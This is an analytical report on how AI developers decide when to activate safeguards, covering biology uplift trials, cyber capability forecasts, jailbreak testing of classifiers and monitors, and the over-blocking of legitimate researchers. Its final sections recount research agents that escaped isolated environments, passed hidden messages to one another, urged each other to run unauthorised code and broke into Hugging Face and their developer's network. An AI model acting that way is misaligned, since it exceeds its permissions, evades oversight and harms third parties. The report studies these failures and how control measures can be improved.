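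Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with models 28 per cent, and the latest models alone between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices evidently left much of the models' ability unused.

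The other trial took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

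The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

This result is only weak evidence that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, but so few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds or made no difference should therefore have lowered their probability of a doubling only from 50 to about 40 per cent after a non-significant result (assuming the usual 5 per cent rate of false positives). The actual counts slightly favoured the internet group, which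 justifies lowering it a little further.

Other results suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the gap could be due to chance. More of the model group also got through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the results as suggesting a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

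To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that access to AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from cutting their chances of success by about a quarter to more than doubling them, so the trial neither established nor ruled out an important effect. It did make a very large effect, which several experts had expected, unlikely.

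The conditions of the trial could bias the result either way. The participants had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to assemble, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

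### What a reanalysis changed

The most important question about the trial is why the models helped so little. Better models might not change much if novices failed because they lacked hand skills that nobody can learn from text. But if the cause was bad advice from the models, we can infer little from the result about later models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA task. The task begins with choosing the right fragments to join, which people can do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. However, many had also requested wrong fragments and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues counted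 27 people who used wrong fragments in their last attempt and another four who used the wrong assembly method.

That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded in the laboratory, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), about double what the original count implied. The true figure may be lower, since people who got the computer work right may also have been better in the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, described the same problem to the Hindustan Times, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

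Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a reason to expect more uplift from current models, but the team has not repeated the trial and nobody has yet measured that uplift. Even so, the 2025 result is now weaker evidence that the danger is low today.

New trials could settle the matter, but they are slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes holding such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on new models between trials. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download.

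### How far should one result move an estimate?

Hong and colleagues' trial is unusual because other researchers recorded how it changed people's estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 27 per cent of the model group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40 and 30 per cent.

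The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, killing at least 100,000 or doing $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

This seems a reasonable response to a surprising but weak result. The respondents had been wrong about how capable novices are, with or without AI. That justified some reduction, but not a large one, because the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three.

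Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would raise their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. They therefore thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. The 2025 trial is evidence against an effect that large, since its 95 per cent interval for the core tasks had an upper limit of 2.62 times.

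The same figures show why waiting for incidents is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Suppose a model that crosses a threshold raises the yearly chance of an outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, and a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has crossed it. A year without an outbreak should lower that estimate to 9.96 per cent. Even an outbreak would raise it only to about 21 per cent, unless investigators could tell whether the people responsible had used AI.

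Incidents are more useful in cybersecurity, where attacks are common and often leave records. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. Such cases provide evidence that laboratory tests do not. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders, so success against them does not show how a model would do against a company that is fighting back. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provided some evidence on that point. But an attack that fails or goes unnoticed may never be recorded, and companies see misuse only on their own systems, so a lack of reported incidents is much weaker evidence than a confirmed incident.

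### The accelerating cyber trend

Trend forecasts estimate when a future model will cross a threshold, which determines how early a developer has to start building safety measures. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It then fits a curve to the best models' results over time to find how quickly the length of these tasks doubles.

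AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, so the revision cut the expected wait from a little over three years to a little under two. A developer that had scheduled an 18-month security project based on the November estimate would have lost most of its margin, even though no model had crossed a capability threshold.

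By May, AISI had tested two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the February estimate then looked too slow. Both models exceeded the two earlier trends by a wide margin. AISI estimates that the six longest tasks take experts more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, including under the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 had come out only the previous September.

AISI does not claim to know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its measurements are also less reliable for the longest tasks. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, few of them have timed human results, and the longest is 12 hours. Because success rates are near 100 per cent, the suite cannot show where the models would begin to fail, which makes the trend line unreliable at the point where a developer most needs it.

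The February figure was fairly solid. Leaving out any single model would have kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements on software tasks. The pace after February is uncertain. Since starting a safeguard too late does more damage than starting it too early, a developer should probably plan its slowest projects around the faster pace until harder tests are available.

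AISI was sensible not to publish a new doubling time in May, because results from two models at the limit of the test were not enough to estimate one. But a developer that uses the trend for planning still has to choose a number, and keeping 4.7 months because it is the last published figure would mean assuming that the two newest models were flukes.

### Forecasters err in both directions

Asking experts is an alternative to extrapolating from past scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites the institute's September 2025 finding that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are widely used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This gives some reason to adjust their forecasts upwards. The paper's panel also disagrees widely about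 future progress. The median forecasts for a hard coding benchmark in 2030 were low, while the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was right or fairly close on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI suspects that some relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

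Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the wet-lab trial, expecting AI to help far more than it did. So a developer cannot correct for expert error by shifting every forecast towards danger. In the handful of cases so far, people have tended to underestimate how fast test scores rise and overestimate how much models with those scores help a novice in a laboratory. A forecast about a threshold usually involves both judgments, and the two errors may or may not partly cancel out.

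Asking the same forecasters the same question repeatedly shows whether their estimates keep moving in one direction, which would suggest that they are reacting too slowly to evidence. In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated for the first time a question from the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. For standby measures, repeating questions about specific thresholds, with dates near enough for the forecasts to be scored, would help more.

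### When should an estimate fall?

If a high test score would raise a developer's threat estimate, a low score has to lower it by some amount. In the worked example, the developer starts with an estimate of 10 per cent. It has an 83 per cent chance of seeing a low score, which would lower the estimate to 2.4 per cent, and a 17 per cent chance of seeing a high one, which would raise it to 47 per cent. The weighted average of these two estimates is the original 10 per cent. Caution can lead a developer to treat every bad result as a warning and every good one as inconclusive, but this gets the arithmetic wrong and means the developer is not really learning from the test. A developer that wants to be cautious should apply that caution when setting the activation point.

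A large reduction in a threat estimate needs evidence that would probably have looked different if the model were dangerous. A good rule-out test would use the current version of the model and give it at least as much computing power and as many tools as a serious attacker would have. The testers would also show that their methods can bring out a comparable ability in a model known to have it. A second kind of evidence that does not share the test's weaknesses would also help, such as a trial with well-trained participants, or months in which skilled outsiders had access and failed to get dangerous help.

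The estimate can also fall because the threat model was wrong. If researchers found that an AI model could explain every step of an attack but that some other obstacle stopped nearly everyone, a high score on the explanations would matter less. The original reading of the wet-lab trial suggested that laboratory skill was such an obstacle. The reanalysis found that part of this obstacle was an error that newer models no longer make, which shows the risk of relaxing safety measures too soon.

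Developers have a practical reason to set the threshold for removing a safeguard well below the threshold for activating it. If a developer activated a safeguard at 2 per cent and removed it at 1.9, minor results would keep switching it on and off, which would confuse users and give attackers openings. The developer might instead wait for the estimate to fall below 1 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, the strong test described above would not be enough by itself to bring the estimate that low, but two low scores on independent tests would.

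Switching a measure off is also a much smaller step than dismantling it. Evidence that today's model is safe lowers *q*, the chance that it has already crossed the threshold. But it may barely change *h*, the chance that a model will cross in a coming month. The case for paying for upkeep rests on *h*. Even after learning of the trial's weak result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected success with AI to rise from 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat of the trial to 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. A developer that agreed with them might relax a classifier for an older model but would want to keep it working for the next one.

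It is unclear whether any developer has stood down a running safeguard because new evidence lowered its estimate of the threat. Outsiders would have trouble telling such a case from one in which the developer had tired of maintaining the safeguard. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification. They note that when a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them, observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a lowering of standards.

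The conditions for revising a threat estimate should be set before the evidence arrives, as Parry and colleagues did when they asked forecasters how they would respond to results that did not yet exist. METR similarly advises companies to think in advance about which trial results would require them to deploy safeguards. Companies could also write down which results would let them switch a safeguard off, which model versions those results cover, and the date by which they must test again.

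## What have developers done when they could not rule out that a threshold was crossed?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to four models without knowing whether the models needed them. The companies had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex safely. For Astra, OpenAI also had to decide whether its own staff could keep working with the model.

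### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections switched on. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had begun preparing after it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February. It judged that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, but the model had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided then to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not the model turned out to need them. It expected the first version to have faults and wanted to start finding them early.

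Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. These results did not show that a novice could build a weapon with its help. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level of protection, and found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not come near the ASL-3 threshold. But it could not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, and it noted that this kind of judgement takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

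Before the release, Anthropic had tested its classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 and paid outside researchers to break them. This and other testing revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company found fixes. Outside auditors had also reviewed an early design of the security controls and suggested changes.

Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses and uses in between, then generated examples of each to train the classifiers, which are themselves language models. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because experts had told the company that AI would help mainly with long projects that require repeated exchanges. The classifiers do not try to stop someone from learning a single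 fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a low enough limit would make stealing them slow and give security staff more chance to notice. Anthropic called its version preliminary and had not yet lowered the limits that far. ASL-3 also does not cover state hackers who specifically target the company or insiders with access to the weights.

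Anthropic published little about the resources its safeguards required or their effect on users. It said that the classifiers needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions, but gave no figures for either. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range that the standard anticipated.

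Anthropic activated the protections for Opus 4 provisionally. It said that it would continue testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have announced a result.

### ChatGPT agent and biology

OpenAI gave public notice before it activated its safeguards for biology. On 18 June 2025, it said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level, at which a model gives meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who want to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on existing models that it considered to be below High, such as o3, which let it use real traffic to correct its software and human review procedures. The company told Axios, in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons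 risk are imminent* (2025), that it needed "near perfection" because people would have to catch, in time, any harmful use that the automated checks missed.

Four weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed evidence. The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about failed virology experiments. On a test of laboratory procedures, it scored higher than any other model but below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found a larger improvement on tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of this kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favours any other model.

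OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent trained not to refuse. The experts thought it could save people with laboratory experience days of research, but they found that it made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Tests with novices were more reassuring. People with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with only ordinary resources such as search engines and one with ChatGPT agent. On questions about one biological agent, the average score was 45 per cent without the AI and 51 per cent with it. On questions about the other, the averages were 38 and 37 per cent. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and concluded that there was none, but the study could have missed a smaller one. The participants also used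 a pre-release version of the product, apparently with safeguards on, so their scores reflect how well the safeguards worked more than what the underlying model could do.

In the end, OpenAI relied on the argument that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, so a series of small improvements could carry a model across it. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that compares each new model only with the last one might never see a jump big enough to make it act.

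The safeguards had taken more than a year to develop. A fast classifier first flags exchanges about biology. A slower reasoning model then assesses how dangerous the flagged content is and blocks anything that would give real help with a weapon. The system checks users' messages, material the agent retrieves and the final answer. Staff can ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Before release, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks. OpenAI patched them, but AISI had not yet tested the updated system.

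OpenAI's restrictions affected some legitimate biologists. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content, but about 35 per cent of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI preferred this to missing more dangerous requests. The restrictions took effect while the company was still building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

The following month, OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking as High. It later reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised biology model, had met the High threshold in its tests. OpenAI was right to expect that a model would eventually reach High, but this does not show that ChatGPT agent had. The wet-lab trial of mid-2025 models also leaves that uncertain, because it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

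### GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks

In December 2025, testers began attacking new safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced them on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It had judged the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be very capable in cybersecurity but below High, the level at which a model makes cyberattacks much easier to carry out at scale.

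This decision followed a clearer rule than the decision on ChatGPT agent did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests that the company uses as early warnings: professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that the model has to break into. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one set, which helped OpenAI justify placing them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. Most of the improvement was on the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It matched the older model on the puzzles and was slightly better on the web flaws (90 against 87 per cent).

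OpenAI cautioned that a High model would have to pass all three sets, but that passing them did not prove a model was High. A single success in 16 attempts counted as completing a scenario, and the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Irregular, a security company, separately tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI therefore no longer had evidence that the model was below High, but it had no proof that the model had reached that level. Sam Altman, the chief executive, went further, writing that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'". Fortune (2026) reported his comment alongside the company's statement that it had no definitive evidence.

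The main new safeguard was a two-stage monitor modelled on the one for biology. It was working by February but fell far short of the near-perfect performance that OpenAI had asked for in biology. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 more that worked on at least four. AISI took only about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78 per cent of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided that these weaknesses did not have to delay the release and said it would fix them.

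OpenAI argued that an attacker would also have to get past its other defences. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, tracks suspicious activity on each account and can suspend users. Repeated jailbreak attempts give these checks more chances to work. People who often use the riskier functions have to verify their identity.

The restrictions particularly affected programmers and security researchers. On a difficult test set, only 37 per cent of the user requests and 24 per cent of the model answers that the monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that flagged requests may go to the older GPT-5.2 model, though the company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. OpenAI offered a route for trusted users on the first day, which it had not done with ChatGPT agent. It also invited security teams that needed a more permissive model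 to apply for a separate programme.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level. By August, it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

### Astra and the Critical level

A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, so delaying Astra's release was not enough. On 7 August, OpenAI had only a few days of internal results and some expert assessments, and it published no scores. It had already built protections for High models, and it had begun to harden its training systems after the Hugging Face incident in July. But some work on Astra was still running under controls the company no longer considered strict enough.

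OpenAI announced isolated environments for testing, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption of Astra's weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements and allowed the rest to continue. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company had voluntarily told the US government it planned to delay the release.

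The evidence became much stronger over the next 25 days. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

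The expert assessment matters most, because the Critical level concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and a benchmark of known flaws cannot test for that directly. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because one of the two definitions of Critical refers to "many" such systems, and it described results on one browser and one operating system. It may have had more evidence than it published, or relied on the other definition, which concerns new strategies for complete attacks.

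On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. In jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably overstate the difference between the two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

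Even so, the model failed to refuse about one in 12 disallowed requests. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account checks to catch those, and it makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. It also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant computing power.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but held back its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers received access first, and more defenders were to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, other users could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but could not use Astra to create exploits.

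OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. The monitor could also affect ordinary users if it wrongly flags an action as unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a company runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

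### How the cases compare

| Model | Warning time | State of the measures on the day | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About three months after the previous model's release | Ready; classifiers for biology only, and preliminary limits on outgoing data | None announced |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Four weeks after the public forecast, with over a year of preparation | Early versions already running on other models; exemption for vetted researchers not ready | Not for this model; GPT-Rosalind-5.5 later met the High threshold |
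| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | At least five weeks, counting from the start of testing | Ready, with known jailbreaks still to fix | Not for this model; OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High |
| Astra (August 2026) | A few days at most | Protections for High running; stricter controls only partly in place | Yes, after 25 days |

The warning times for the first three models depended partly on the companies' choices. A developer that finds a safeguard unfinished can gain time by postponing the release, though it loses revenue. It can therefore have every safeguard in force on launch day even if it started late. OpenAI could not gain time this way with Astra because its own staff were already using it.

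Only Astra's activation led to a confirmed finding about the model itself. The other three were not necessarily mistakes, because a developer that activates a safeguard at a 2 per cent chance of a crossing, as in the earlier example, should expect many of its activations to involve models below the threshold. If later tests confirmed a crossing in nearly every case, the developer would probably be waiting too long to activate its safeguards. But a low rate of confirmation makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish sensible caution from poor testing.

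OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking and the later GPT-5 models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, the same treatment in biology as ChatGPT agent instead of returning to lighter protections. This is understandable, since each new model was at least as likely to have crossed the threshold. But a precaution can become permanent this way without anyone establishing that the first model needed it, while false alarms continue to affect users.

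### The dispute over "cannot rule out"

When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model crossed a threshold, it tells the public something about the limits of its tests, but not how likely it thinks the crossing is. The phrase could describe a probability of 3 per cent or 90 per cent. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company's response is proportionate, or whether it would make the same decision about a similar model.

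*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on the company's own tests. If those results could not rule out that the agent had crossed the High threshold, it is fair to ask why OpenAI was confident that o3 had not. OpenAI could cite the agent's better results on research tasks and the early safeguards it had already put on o3, but it never published a level of performance that would have separated the two models.

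*ChatGPT Agent* notes that the AI Lab Watch blog also complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had implemented its security controls for High models. The published standard is so vague that an outsider would struggle to disprove a claim that it had. A company that says it is treating a model as High therefore commits itself to little unless it also specifies which safeguards follow.

OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber ability. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the company said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so, but admitted that it had no robust test for this. OpenAI therefore treated a lack of proof as a reason for safeguards when it assessed cyber ability, but as a reason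 against them when it assessed autonomy. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but only after the fact, which it conceded could not prevent harm.

Astra raises a similar problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework used a full halt as a placeholder rule for Critical models, but on 7 August the company paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. It could argue that those controls were the adequate safeguards the placeholder required. But by saying only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it avoided having to explain publicly whether the stricter rule applied.

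Supporters of precautionary activation reply that the alternative is to wait for proof, which might come only after someone has done serious harm. OpenAI made this argument in June 2025, saying it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, wrote in a public post quoted by Fortune (2025) that releasing ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it would enable a novice to cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommends OpenAI's decision to other developers as a model of the precaution that new technologies need.

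Anthropic's experience supports this reply. If tests take longer to interpret as a model gets closer to a threshold, a rule that required a firm finding before safeguards applied would delay them longest when the danger was greatest. It would also give a company a reason to keep its testing inconclusive, because it could avoid the safeguards until it had an answer.

The reply is a convincing defence of acting early, but it doesn't address the complaint about disclosure. A company can activate a safeguard before it is certain that a threshold was crossed and still publish a rough probability, the test results that kept it from ruling out a crossing, and the results that would change its mind. OpenAI came closest to this when it named the three sets of tests that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. For Astra, it gave an early warning and then a fuller account of the evidence less than a month later.

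Anthropic's policy at the time addressed part of the problem. It required the higher standard if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Uncertainty therefore brought the same obligations as a confirmed crossing, so Anthropic would have gained nothing by leaving the question open. The company still had to decide for itself how far below the threshold was far enough.

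## What is ready if a model acts outside its limits?

The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex worried mainly that people might misuse these models. Developers also need measures for a model that exceeds its limits without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had built several such measures but had not applied the most useful ones to the work that went wrong.

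OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. Many of these agents were supposed to work alone on isolated virtual computers with no internet access. During training in May and June, some found ways to leave messages for each other and get online. In July, agents taking a cyberattack test called ExploitGym did the same. When they got stuck, they searched other companies' systems for answers and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

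| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left the first messages on a shared internal service, then reached the internet through it | One team noticed both kinds of activity in late May |
| 26 June–4 July | Gained administrator rights over the service and overloaded it until it failed | Opened a security incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
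| 8 July | Got back online and recreated the message board | Did not notice |
| 10–12 July | Found login credentials for Hugging Face, broke in and spread across its servers | Did not notice |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research network | Received a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack and announced it |

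OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sightings and the break-in, far more warning than it got with Astra. It also had a monitoring system that it could have extended to the tests. Six weeks would probably have been enough to do so, since OpenAI required monitoring for this kind of work by 18 August, about four weeks after it discovered the break-in.

The warning did not reach the people who could act on it. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service and fixed it. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages, but the agents were communicating again by 8 July.

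### Safeguards that did not cover the tests

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to underestimating the model.

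If staff decide what to monitor by how dangerous a model seems, they will leave a model they underestimate unmonitored and lose the evidence that would have corrected their estimate. A developer usually knows more about a model's permissions than about its abilities, so it can avoid some of this problem by monitoring any model that can run code or reach a network, however capable it appears.

OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced safeguards so that it could fully test the models' cyber abilities. This is a good reason to remove refusals, since testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. It is a much weaker reason to leave out monitoring, which can record what an agent does without stopping it from attempting the task.

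The isolated environment was in place and OpenAI had tested it, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI was relying on the environment to contain a model while still measuring how well that model could hack. A developer can't avoid this problem entirely, because it has to run the test somewhere, but it can assume the first barrier will fail and put a monitor and a second barrier behind it.

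OpenAI's written policy did not clearly cover the tests either. The company's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when it deployed a model with High cyber ability internally at large scale, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025). A test may not count as a deployment, so OpenAI could have followed the wording and still left the agents unmonitored.

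After the incident, OpenAI examined what its other safeguards would have done. It found that adding the standard instructions and software from ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A system that reviews what agents do would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. The monitoring that OpenAI had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

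These results do not show that the product safeguards would have prevented the break-in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. If agents attacked infrastructure on half of them, a hundredfold reduction would still leave four or five attacks, and one successful agent could tell the others how it got out. The monitoring result is more encouraging because a day is long enough for people to intervene. But during its investigation, OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising the behaviour it had just seen, so the result may partly reflect hindsight and is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitors would catch a different kind of escape.

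### Wider monitoring and faster alerts

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. The July research model would probably have met this condition. But the rule depends on an estimate of capability, so it could miss a smaller model that staff had underestimated.

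OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous agent could keep running for about an hour after the system first detects it.

A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took about a day to spread from their first foothold at Hugging Face to several groups of its servers. That may soon be too slow. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Agents working at that pace could do a great deal before a person had read the alert.

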